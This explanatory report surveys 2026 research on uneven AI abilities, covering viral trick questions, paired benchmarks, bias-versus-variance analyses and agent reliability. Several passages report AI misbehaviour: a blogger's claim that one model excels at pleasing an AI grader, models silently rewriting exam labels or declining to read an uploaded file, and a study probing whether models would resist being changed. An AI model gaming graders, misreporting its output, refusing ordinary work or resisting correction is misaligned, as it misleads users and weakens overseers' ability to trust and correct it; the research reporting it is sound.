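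Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, turn the idea into a number. People are uneven too, so these Google DeepMind researchers count a model as jagged only if its strengths and weaknesses differ from the human pattern. For each test $i$ they take the model's score $x_i$ and the human mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and calculate

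$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

cutting off anything beyond 3 in either direction. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these values across tests. A model that is two standard deviations better than people at everything has an index of zero.

They give an example using AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human mean in mathematics and 1.02 below it on the puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro was above the mean on both, by 2.29 and 0.47, and its index was 0.91. Two tests are too few to describe a model, and the researchers offer the figures only as an illustration. The index also depends on the tests' ceilings. A model with perfect scores on both would be 2.50 and 1.57 standard deviations above the human means, so its index would still be about 0.47.

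### Why it happens

Researchers have proposed several causes, and the quality of the evidence for them varies widely. The best-known explanation for spelling mistakes is that language models read tokens, which are whole words or parts of words, instead of individual letters. According to *Jagged Intelligence*, an anonymous set of notes on Karpathy's views, a model receives "strawberry" as pieces such as "str" and "awberry" and has to work out the letters inside them indirectly. This explanation can help users predict failures, because it implies that spelling, rhyming and letter-counting should be weak spots.

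Token splitting doesn't obviously explain why o1-preview solved a 19-letter anagram and failed a 5-letter one, because both depend on letters. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) set out to explain uneven ability by training a small language model to solve the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. Token splitting can't be at work there either, because every tile had its own token.

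Another proposed cause is that some tasks, or some answers, are rare in the training data. Analogue clocks are the standard example. Photographs of clocks on the web tend to show the same few times, such as ten past ten, so a model can learn the usual times without learning to read the hands. Exame's *IA resolve questões de nível PhD, mas erra ao ler um relógio* (2026) describes a study by researchers in China and Spain in which models struggled most with unusual dials and hands, as we would expect if rarity were the cause. Zhou and colleagues' geography questions also fit this explanation, since accuracy fell as cities became less well known. But people also find obscure cities hard, so rarity often makes a model's errors easier to predict.

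The errors that surprise people come from familiar-looking questions with unusual answers. Researchers at Salesforce gave two reasoning models the puzzle about ferrying a fox, a chicken and some corn across a river, but with a boat big enough to take everything at once. Both models answered with the usual series of crossings.

Some experimental evidence suggests that training can leave gaps of this sort. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026), researchers trained small neural networks on a task that depends on a simpler one. The networks learned the parts of the simpler task that they needed, and their grasp of the rest got worse. Their average error on ordinary inputs was less than a thirtieth of the limit the researchers had set for success, but their probabilities could be wrong by about 25 percentage points on inputs built to expose the gaps. The researchers think the half-learned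 simpler task explains only part of the failures, and networks this small may not be a good guide to a commercial chatbot.

Karpathy puts more weight on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. A program can do the scoring when a mathematics problem has a known answer or when code has to pass tests, but nobody has a program that can score tact. According to a different page of notes on his views, also called *Jagged Intelligence*, Karpathy thinks models are strongest where results are easy to check, and that their performance elsewhere depends on what developers happen to put in the training data. For example, GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5, which he attributes mostly to someone at OpenAI adding a lot of chess data, although people assumed the cause was the model's size.

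That is a second-hand anecdote, and Morris and colleagues say only that this kind of training may increase jaggedness. The explanation fits some recent complaints. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He also thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will like. But ease of checking can't fully explain the failures, because a program can check a count of mugs in a photograph as easily as it can check algebra, and models still miscount mugs. Developers also have to think a skill is worth training.

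*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people. One asks how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Across 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Longer reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text and symbols. This is good evidence that weak perception is a separate cause of failure, since reasoning can't recover a detail that the model never picked up from the picture. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed in 1988 that computers needed less computation for high-level reasoning than for basic perception.

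The remaining possible explanation is memory. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey, reports that language models have limited working memory and that old information interferes with newer updates far more than it does in people. A model reading a long email thread might therefore use a meeting time that a later message had changed. Deployed models also don't normally learn from use. A person can remember a correction the next day, but a model's parameters stay the same until its developer retrains it.

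*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) also points to metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking and change approach. It describes Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, struggling with a chess endgame even though it had tools and feedback. A competent adult usually finds a way around a weak spot, for example by studying harder after a bad mark.

The clearest evidence on memory comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player must discover the rules and the goal. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. With a harness that preserved the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, it scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The games and the model were the same, so the 37-point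 difference depended on what the model could carry forward.

### The profile in late 2026

Kelly and colleagues mention both models failing simple tasks and AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. No single test covers both extremes, but recent scores on ordinary and professional work vary widely.

| Test | What it asks for | Result |
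| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's First Exam | Questions that are easy for people | 96–98% on one try (top five models) |
| Analogue clocks | Telling the time | About 50% (a leading model in Stanford's *AI Index 2026*) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Working out the rules of an unfamiliar game | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| ShellBench | Everyday errands using email, calendars and receipts | Right on all three runs for under half of tasks (GPT-6 Astra) |
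| MKA | Professional work from drawings, scans and spreadsheets | 56.6% of the harder criteria (Claude Fable 5.2) |

These percentages aren't directly comparable. Kelly and colleagues found that the top five models averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every run and every close variant of a question. The clock figure, from April, is the oldest in the table. OpenAI itself measured the OSWorld score, and reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took almost twice as long per task.

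MKA is difficult for people too. Google DeepMind and the testing company Artificial Analysis built its 200 tasks with experts from 83 occupations, and each task would take an experienced specialist three to eight hours. One task requires the model to compare a building's floor plans, sections and elevations and find where the doors and windows don't match. The top-scoring model met 56.6% of the harder requirements on average, according to Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026), and the top three models scored too close together to rank.

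The tasks in ShellBench are closer to what people would call easy. Agents (models that take actions with software) have to handle messages, out-of-date information and phishing emails. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks*, the agents failed to allow for picking up a child from school in 79.5% of cases and recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3%.

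Some of the unevenness comes from the set-up rather than the model. GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on ShellBench in the Pi harness but lost to it in Claude Code. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. Overall, the choice of model affected scores more than the harness did, but the harness had a larger effect on stronger models. In ordinary use, people may not know which model they have. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, points out that ChatGPT's voice mode runs on a much older and weaker model than most users would guess. A silly answer to a simple spoken question is therefore very little evidence about OpenAI's best system.

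### Is it evening out?

There is a good case that AI abilities are becoming less jagged. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) reports significant progress on these easy questions in only six months. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels. Mollick thinks that jaggedness is no longer mainly about simple errors. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he describes several large projects he gave Claude Fable 5.2, including rebuilding W. H. Auden's notoriously demanding 1941 literature course as something enjoyable. He found no major errors in the finished website, but the first version was dull and the second was a childish game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but it hadn't identified any of them itself.

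Mitchell thinks the failures have persisted as systems have improved. She quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this "a very fundamental thing". Morris and colleagues also describe jaggedness as a structural property of current models, although their own example shows it shrinking. *Cognitive Dark Matter* acknowledges that developers may fix its chess example, perhaps before the article appears, but argues that such surprising failures can be traced to specific cognitive abilities that current models lack. Mowshowitz's complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that progress can also reverse, since he had thought models no longer misread their users' wishes.

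The scores support the first view on simple questions and the second on long tasks with many details to track. Mollick's examples suggest that some of the remaining gaps are in taste and judgement, where people may disagree about whether the model made a mistake. Someone could fairly safely predict that a model may misjudge what they find interesting, but that prediction is much less specific than "it can't read a clock".

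Tests of easy questions can't measure how common the surprising failures are, because their designers select for them. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if the failure would strike people as absurd. A model that fails a question once in four tries will often do better on it when it tries again, so some apparent progress on such a set could come from how the questions were chosen. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling questions across the whole range of human difficulty without first checking which ones the models failed. The newest models they tested date from 2023. Running the same test on the models of 2026, with tools and reasoning switched on, would show whether there is now a level of difficulty below which people can stop checking the answers.

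## What happened to the trick questions that chatbots famously got wrong?

Since 2024, a few simple questions have become famous because chatbots got them wrong. Most spread as screenshots on social media. People have cited the wrong answers as proof that language models can't reason, and later cited newer models' correct answers as proof that the problem had gone away.

| Question | When it spread | Usual wrong answer | Likely cause | Later models |
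| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How many times does the letter r appear in "strawberry"? | Summer 2024 | Two | Models read tokens, not letters | Reasoning models, from o1-preview (September 2024) on, can spell the word out and count |
| Which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9? | July 2024 | 9.11 | 9.11 does come after 9.9 in software versions and dates | Reasoning models usually get it right |
| Is there a seahorse emoji? | September 2025 | Yes, followed by some other emoji | Many people also remember one | In a June 2026 test, some open models still described invented things as real |
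| Should I walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? | February 2026 | Walk | The short distance outweighs the need to bring the car | Five of 53 models were already reliable in February 2026, but some strong models failed similar questions in July |
| A well-known riddle with one detail changed | Repeatedly since 2023 | The answer to the original riddle | Familiar wording | Strong models got 92 or 93 of 94 traps right in a May 2026 test |

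The evidence in the first two rows is the weakest, because most of it consists of screenshots and demonstrations, and the dates are approximate. Tokens also explain less than people often assume. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of research articles on the inner workings of language models, describes a model that tracks its position in a line by adding up the lengths of the tokens, so a model can learn how long its tokens are without seeing the letters. A reasoning model can also write a word out letter by letter before it counts.

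The seahorse emoji question is unusual because many people make the same mistake. The emoji has never existed, but according to heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, some Reddit and TikTok users were sure that it did or once had. duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* (2025) quotes Theia Vogel, an independent AI researcher, who suggests that models either picked up the belief from human writing or inferred it from the many other sea creatures that have emojis.

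The false belief doesn't explain why the chatbots then printed a string of other animals. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* proposes that a model prepares to print an emoji by combining its internal representations of "seahorse" and "emoji". This works for a real emoji, but no seahorse emoji exists to match the combination, so the model prints a different one. In one run on the test site seahorse-bench, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b began with "yes" and tried a shell, then a dolphin.

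### Fifty metres to the car wash

The car-wash question is the best documented of the five, because people tested it properly within days. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a Mastodon post on 15 February 2026, in which all four chat assistants recommended walking. Four days later Opper, a company that sells access to many AI models, published a larger test. It asked each model once and then ten more times, making it choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason (Wunderlich, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*).

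Eleven models chose to drive on the single try. In ten later runs, 33 never did, and only five did every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Their developers released all five before the question spread, so it is very unlikely that anyone had patched them. Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, did better than Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was right four times out of ten.

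Some of the single-try passes were flukes. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, passed its single try by choosing to drive, but its reason was that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In ten later runs, it gave the same argument every time but chose to walk. The first answer alone would have suggested that Sonar understood the question.

To find out why models choose to walk, Li and colleagues took seven models whose internal probabilities they could read and varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For each distance $d$ they calculated

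$$s(d) = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive}),$$

which is positive when the model favours walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. A model that understood the need to bring the car would have a negative score for the car wash at every distance. Instead, the car-wash curve had nearly the same shape as the coffee-shop curve and was just lower, by a roughly constant amount that ranged from 2.0 to 10.1 depending on the model.

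The need to bring the car was therefore one factor among others and didn't decide the answer. In six of the seven models, the short distance outweighed it, and they switched to driving only when the distance reached 200 metres to 3 kilometres, depending on the model. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, chose to drive at every distance. But its preference for walking was weak even for coffee 10 metres away (0.9), so a shift of 2.5 towards driving was enough to produce the right answer. In Opper's test, which also asked for a reason, the same model was right once in ten tries.

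### Patched or cured?

A later model may get a famous question right because its developer added the question to the training data, or because the many articles discussing it ended up there. Neither makes the model better at similar questions. To check whether the underlying weakness is fixed, a tester needs new questions with the same structure and different details, preferably written before seeing how any model answers them. If a model gets the original right and the new ones wrong, it probably learned the original's answer from its training data.

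The new questions should include some without the trap. A model that has learned to always recommend driving will be right whenever the car has to be at the car wash, but wrong when a customer only wants to buy a gift card there and should walk.

Li and colleagues built such a test from 100 pairs of everyday scenarios. In each pair, a small edit removes an unstated condition and reverses the right answer. For example, replacing a couch with a lamp turns something too heavy to carry into something a person can carry. Human raters had to agree on the answers, and the researchers fixed the questions before showing them to any model, so they couldn't pick the ones that models failed. Let $p_A$ be how often a model chooses the action that the condition calls for when the condition applies, and $p_R$ how often it makes the same choice when the condition doesn't apply. The difference,

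$$S = p_A - p_R,$$

is 1 for a model that always responds correctly to the edit and 0 for one that ignores it. Li and colleagues ran ten models in July 2026, seven times on each question.

| | Chose the action when it was needed | Chose it when it wasn't | $S$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
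| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

An ordinary test would include only the questions behind the first column of figures, and Claude Opus 4.6 would rank first with a perfect score. On the paired test, it ranked fourth of ten. All ten models applied a nonexistent condition more often than they missed a real one. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the same raters' answers were used to choose which questions to keep.

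Models still had the weakness behind the car-wash question. They did worst on questions in which something has to be physically present at the destination, getting 73% right on average, compared with 92% to 100% for the other kinds. GPT-5.4 got 47% of the physical-presence questions right. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models correctly chose to drive 46% of the time on average.

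Prompts that seem to fix the problem also need a paired test. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the car-wash question wrong in all 20 tries without added instructions, but was right 85% of the time when told to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 100 times out of 100 with those instructions alone. When the researchers put the same instructions inside longer prompts of the kind companies use in products, the model was right in none of 20 tries with one prompt and six of 20 with another.

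Li and colleagues had four models list the conditions for reaching the stated goal before answering. On an earlier, unpaired set of 500 questions, this raised the share that GPT-5.4 got right every time from 65.8% to 74.8%. On the paired questions, GPT-5.4 spotted real conditions as well as before but was more likely to apply ones that didn't exist.

*PhantomBench* (2026), a wider test of the seahorse type, suggests something similar. It tested open models on terms and entities that don't exist. Six models responded as if the thing were real 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant, but only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. Google's Gemma 3 did worst, at 73.3%, and Llama 3.1 8B did best, at 7.3%. The models that declined most often on invented things also tended to decline more often on real ones, so part of their success was general caution. These are small models, and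 their scores don't carry over to the leading commercial ones.

### Collections of trick questions

SimpleBench is the best-known benchmark made of such questions. It has more than 200 multiple-choice questions on everyday physical situations, social situations and wording traps. Its creators keep most of them private, which makes it hard for developers to fix a model's answers to specific questions. In 2024 the creators reported an average score of 83.7% for nine people without specialist knowledge and 41.7% for o1-preview, the best model they had tested. By the end of 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached about 76%. Most of that improvement is probably real, because the questions were private. It is harder to say whether the remaining gap is real, since an average over nine people could easily be several points off.

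Other collections give very different results for the same models. *Historical run · GPT vs Opus · May 2026* (calvinnwq, 2026) tested recent GPT and Claude Opus models on 94 altered riddles, wording traps and common-sense questions. Four of the six runs got 93 right and the other two got 92. This is one person's test, with the models mostly at their highest reasoning settings.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested 12 models on 1,145 questions that ask for help with something impossible and include numbers that make the question look like a calculation. For example, the user wants to carry water in a slotted spoon, use a lighter 50 metres under water, or buy umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. A model passes only if it identifies the problem and doesn't then offer a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 54.8%, GPT-5.5 got 45.5%, and eight of the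 12 models scored below 30%.

GPT-5.5 got at least 98% on one set of traps and under half on the other. Wu and colleagues tested their questions on a strong reasoning model, kept those it failed, and rewrote those that were too easy for it. They say the benchmark doesn't estimate how often these failures happen in everyday use. It is better for comparing models, and those comparisons suggest slow progress. Opus 4.7 scored about ten points higher than Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 scored four points higher than GPT-5.4.

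Models sometimes recognised the problem and went ahead anyway, as the Chinese model GLM-5.1 did on 44% of the questions. Wu and colleagues also found that models could often supply the relevant common sense when asked about it outside the misleading task. Someone who asks a model whether a slotted spoon holds water, and gets the right answer, could easily conclude that it will also handle a task that depends on that fact.

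### How much a famous failure proves

Selection affects viral questions even more than benchmarks. Suppose users ask each of two models a million simple questions a day, and one model gets 1 in 1,000 wrong while the other gets 1 in 10,000 wrong. The first makes 1,000 mistakes a day and the second makes 100. Either is enough to produce a funny screenshot, so a screenshot hardly helps anyone tell the two models apart. People are also more likely to share mistakes that surprise them.

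According to IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge*, some skeptics took the car-wash answers as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent after all. About 80% of Opper's 530 repeated runs, on models from many companies, ended in a recommendation to walk. These results are better evidence than a screenshot, and good evidence of a shared weakness on this type of question, though we can infer little from them about how often such questions come up.

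People fail some of these questions too. Opper had a polling company ask 10,000 people the car-wash question with the same two options, and 28.5% chose to walk. Wunderlich had expected far fewer. Some respondents may have tapped a button without thinking, but users also read chatbot answers quickly, so careful people would be the wrong baseline for some purposes.

The clearest case of an inflated human baseline is a reading comprehension test. Dentella and colleagues (2024) gave people and language models short statements about who did what to whom, each followed by a question. People got about 90% right and did better than every model. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the human part with 120 new participants. Half saw the statement and question together and got 85.2% right. The rest saw the question only after the statement had disappeared,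 and got 73.0%. GPT-4 and Falcon, another 2023 model, beat the second group, and the reasoning models o1-mini and GPT-5 beat both.

One could object to hiding the statement, because a model can look back at the text at any time. Rakshit and colleagues argue that reading once is closer to how people normally understand language. But even for people who could reread, the figure was below 90%, partly because the original study had counted two very easy attention checks in the human score.

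The questions were also odd. One states that Mary kissed Cleo and Alice and asks whether Mary was kissed. The expected answer is no, although a reasonable person might assume that somebody kissed her back. Both people and some of the weaker models did worse on such questions. When new participants reviewed 840 of the models' longer answers, they accepted 191 that the original researchers had marked wrong and rejected only 54 that the researchers had marked right.

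### Did knowing the trick help anyone predict the next failure?

None of these studies asked people who knew the car-wash question to forecast how models would do on new ones, but the results allow a rough estimate of how they would have fared. In February 2026, a prediction that every model would recommend walking would have been right for 424 of the 530 responses Opper collected (80%). In July, the same prediction would have been right for only 27% of responses to Li and colleagues' physical-presence questions. The models and questions differed, so not all of the drop reflects progress. Still, by July the prediction was usually wrong for most models, although it was usually right for GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout.

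Checking those answers first still made sense because 27% of them were wrong, compared with 8% or less of the answers to the other kinds of question.

How long the question kept fooling chatbots depended on the developer. In Opper's ten runs, Claude Opus 4.5 never got it right and Opus 4.6 always did, so the prediction that Anthropic's strongest models would fail was out of date before the question became famous. OpenAI's GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, but the later GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right. In May, Horrocks (2026), in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, put a similar question to chatbots through their ordinary interfaces. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word. With reasoning on, all but GPT-5.4 were right.

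Horrocks ran most configurations only once, so individual results may be luck. Still, the pattern in the GPT models suggests that the reasoning setting was a better guide to failure than the version number. Newer versions weren't always better. DeepSeek R1 failed in April and passed in May after an update, but Mistral's new default model failed in all three modes, while its predecessor had passed in two.

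Someone who concluded from the car wash question that models generally overlook unstated conditions would have made worse predictions. Outside the physical-presence questions, the models in Li and colleagues' test rarely overlooked a condition and more often applied one that wasn't there.

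## Are the errors of strong models systematic or random?

When Opper asked 53 models the car-wash question ten times each, 33 wrongly recommended walking every time, and 15 gave different answers on different runs. Someone who has seen one of the 33 fail can be fairly sure it will give the same answer again, but for one of the 15 they can only know how often it answers wrongly. Statisticians use "bias" for a tendency to err in the same way each time and "variance" for the scatter between repeated tries.

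For numerical estimates, the two add up to the total error. If $a$ is the model's answer on one run, $\bar a$ its average over many runs and $x$ the true value, then

$$E[(a-x)^2] = (\bar a - x)^2 + E[(a-\bar a)^2].$$

The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Suppose three models each estimate the height of a 100-metre building four times.

| Model | Answers (metres) | Average | Squared bias | Variance | Total error |
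| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 110, 110, 110, 110 | 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 90, 110, 90, 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| C | 102, 114, 102, 114 | 108 | 64 | 36 | 100 |

All three models have the same mean squared error, 100. Model A always overestimates the height by 10, so an observer who knows this can subtract 10 and get the exact height. Subtracting 8 from Model C's answers cuts its error to 36. No fixed correction reduces Model B's error, but averaging its answers does.

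"Systematic" can mean that a model repeats the same error on the same question or that its errors follow a pattern across questions. Only a pattern across questions lets people predict failures on new ones. Suppose a model always overestimates the height of one building by 10 metres, underestimates a second by 6 and overestimates a third by 3. Its error on each building is pure bias, because it never varies, but an observer who has seen only these estimates can't predict whether the model will guess too high or too low for a fourth.

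### The "hot mess" experiments

Hägele, Gema and colleagues measured the first kind of consistency in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They wanted to know whether advanced AI systems will fail by competently pursuing the wrong goal, which would look like bias, or by behaving erratically, which would look like variance. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance:

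$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i},$$

where $i$ runs over the questions. It is 0 if the model always repeats its mistakes and 1 if its mistakes cancel out completely on average.

For yes/no questions scored by squared error, error-incoherence is the chance that a model would get a question right if asked again, after one of its wrong answers is picked at random. If a model gets one question right nine times in ten and another right one time in ten, nine out of ten of its errors come from the second question. A rerun of that question would probably fail too, so the model's error-incoherence is only 0.18. Hägele and colleagues mostly used a more complicated version for probabilities, but found that simpler versions gave similar results.

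The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included MMLU, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), questionnaires about safety-relevant attitudes, such as whether the model would resist being changed, and SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and automatic tests check the result. On the two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and GPQA, the researchers also varied the worked examples in the prompt. Some of what they count as variance therefore comes from changes in the prompt, and an observer might in principle learn to predict those effects.

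The clearest result is that, in every setting, error-incoherence was highest on the questions where models reasoned longest or took the most actions. Harder questions take longer, so another analysis compared longer and shorter runs on the same question, split at the median amount of reasoning. The longer runs were considerably more incoherent but about as accurate. A user who notices that a model is taking unusually long therefore learns little about whether the answer will be wrong, but can expect a wrong answer to be less likely to recur if the model is run again.

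Long reasoning doesn't seem harmful in itself. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suggest that a larger budget lets a model go back and correct itself.

The results on model size are less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU at every level of difficulty. As the models grew, their remaining errors on easy questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, errors became less consistent or stayed about the same, and the researchers call the trend towards inconsistency noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

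### Criticisms

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the researchers define "incoherence" technically but draw conclusions that rely on its ordinary meaning. A broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent by their definition. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost completely incoherent, although it hardly ever makes mistakes. He also argues that most of the experiments show larger models becoming more coherent or staying the same. For Google's Gemma 3 models, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

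One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The researcher also acknowledged that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. Another researcher, Sohl-Dickstein, defended the measure. He agrees that its relationship with model size is complex, but calls its relationship with task length extremely robust.

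A commenter called even that result trivial because models make more mistakes on harder tasks, but those mistakes could still be consistent. If a model always fails a hard question in the same way, its error on that question is all bias. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* makes a better objection. A short argument may make only one or two answers to a multiple-choice question look plausible, while a long one can make a case for more. Longer runs would then produce more varied answers because of the question, regardless of the model.

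The pattern might not be a property of the models, which matters a great deal for extrapolating to future systems. It matters less for anticipating errors, because long reasoning would go with inconsistent errors either way. For that purpose, the bigger limitation is that the models all date from 2025 and the measure covers only consistency within a question. If variance accounts for a high share of the error, the model isn't repeating one mistake, but a low share doesn't establish that its mistakes follow a pattern people could learn.

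### Running the same task again

More recent models also give different results on repeated runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two sets of tasks. The first was 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves searching the web and handling files. The second came from τ-bench, where the model acts as an airline's customer service agent, and included only the 26 tasks whose answer keys others had checked.

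Each model attempted every task five times. If $\hat p$ is the share of runs that succeed on a task, its consistency is

$$(2\hat p - 1)^2,$$

which is 1 when all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 when one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 when the split is three to two. Average consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. Where possible, the researchers had turned off the random choice of words. Answers can still vary because the servers that run a model don't always do the arithmetic in the same order.

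Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. The consistency formula may also contribute, because it gives a perfect score to a model that fails a task every time, which weaker models do more often. This scoring still makes sense for an observer trying to predict failures, since a model that always fails a task is easy to predict.

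The researchers also had GPT-4o reword each task in five ways without changing its meaning. Models coped well when the software around them returned errors, but many were still sensitive to rewording, as Zhou and colleagues had found with older models. The newest models were only modestly better. Overall reliability, which combined consistency, robustness to such changes and the quality of the models' own confidence estimates, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, rising moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Two benchmarks with one software set-up each can't represent all the work people give to agents, and the researchers say other set-ups could produce different results.

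Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, found both systematic and random errors when they tested 12 chatbots through the normal web interfaces. They uploaded a 60-question medical exam to each chatbot three times, each time asking for a table with eight details about each question, such as its difficulty and chapter.

| Model | Runs with a full table | Questions with all eight details right, in those runs |
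| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| GLM-5.1 | 2 of 3 | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2 of 3 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1 of 3 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 3 | 25.6% |

GLM-5.1 declined to read the file on one run, and Gemini twice replied that it was only a language model. A user who had seen only one good run from either model would have thought it perfect. GPT-5.5 did the job every time but kept shortening or rewriting the descriptions of what each question tested. This error was systematic, and a user who had compared one table with the exam could have predicted that it would recur on the next run. Three runs are too few to estimate a failure rate.

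The random failures were easier to notice, because a refusal is obviously not a finished table. On one question, though, four of the models independently replaced the examiner's label with a different one without noting the change. Comparing their answers with each other wouldn't have exposed it.

### Half the time, or four times in five

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures models by the length of the tasks they can do, based on how long the tasks take human experts. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which METR predicts it will succeed 80% of the time, so it is always shorter.

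How much shorter depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A common way to model this is an S-shaped curve

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the task length, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets the steepness. Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of $h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$. If $h$ is four hours and $\beta$ is 1, the 80% horizon is one hour. If $\beta$ is 0.5, so that success falls more gradually, it is 15 minutes. A person who hears that a model "can do four-hour tasks" may therefore be wrong about its reliability on much shorter ones.

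Neither horizon shows whether a model's errors come from bias or variance. For example, if ten tasks each take an expert four hours, one model might always complete the same five, while another has an even chance on each. Both succeed half the time, but a user could learn which five tasks to give the first model. With the second, the user could predict only that about five tasks would fail.

Task length is also an uneven guide to difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AI barely changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, then rises steadily. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An 80% horizon between 2 and 30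 minutes is also hard to estimate precisely, because a slight change in a model's ability could move it a long way.

The 50% time horizons are also becoming less certain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one statistical mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and that the results depend more on modelling choices as fewer tasks remain that models can't do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) concludes that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

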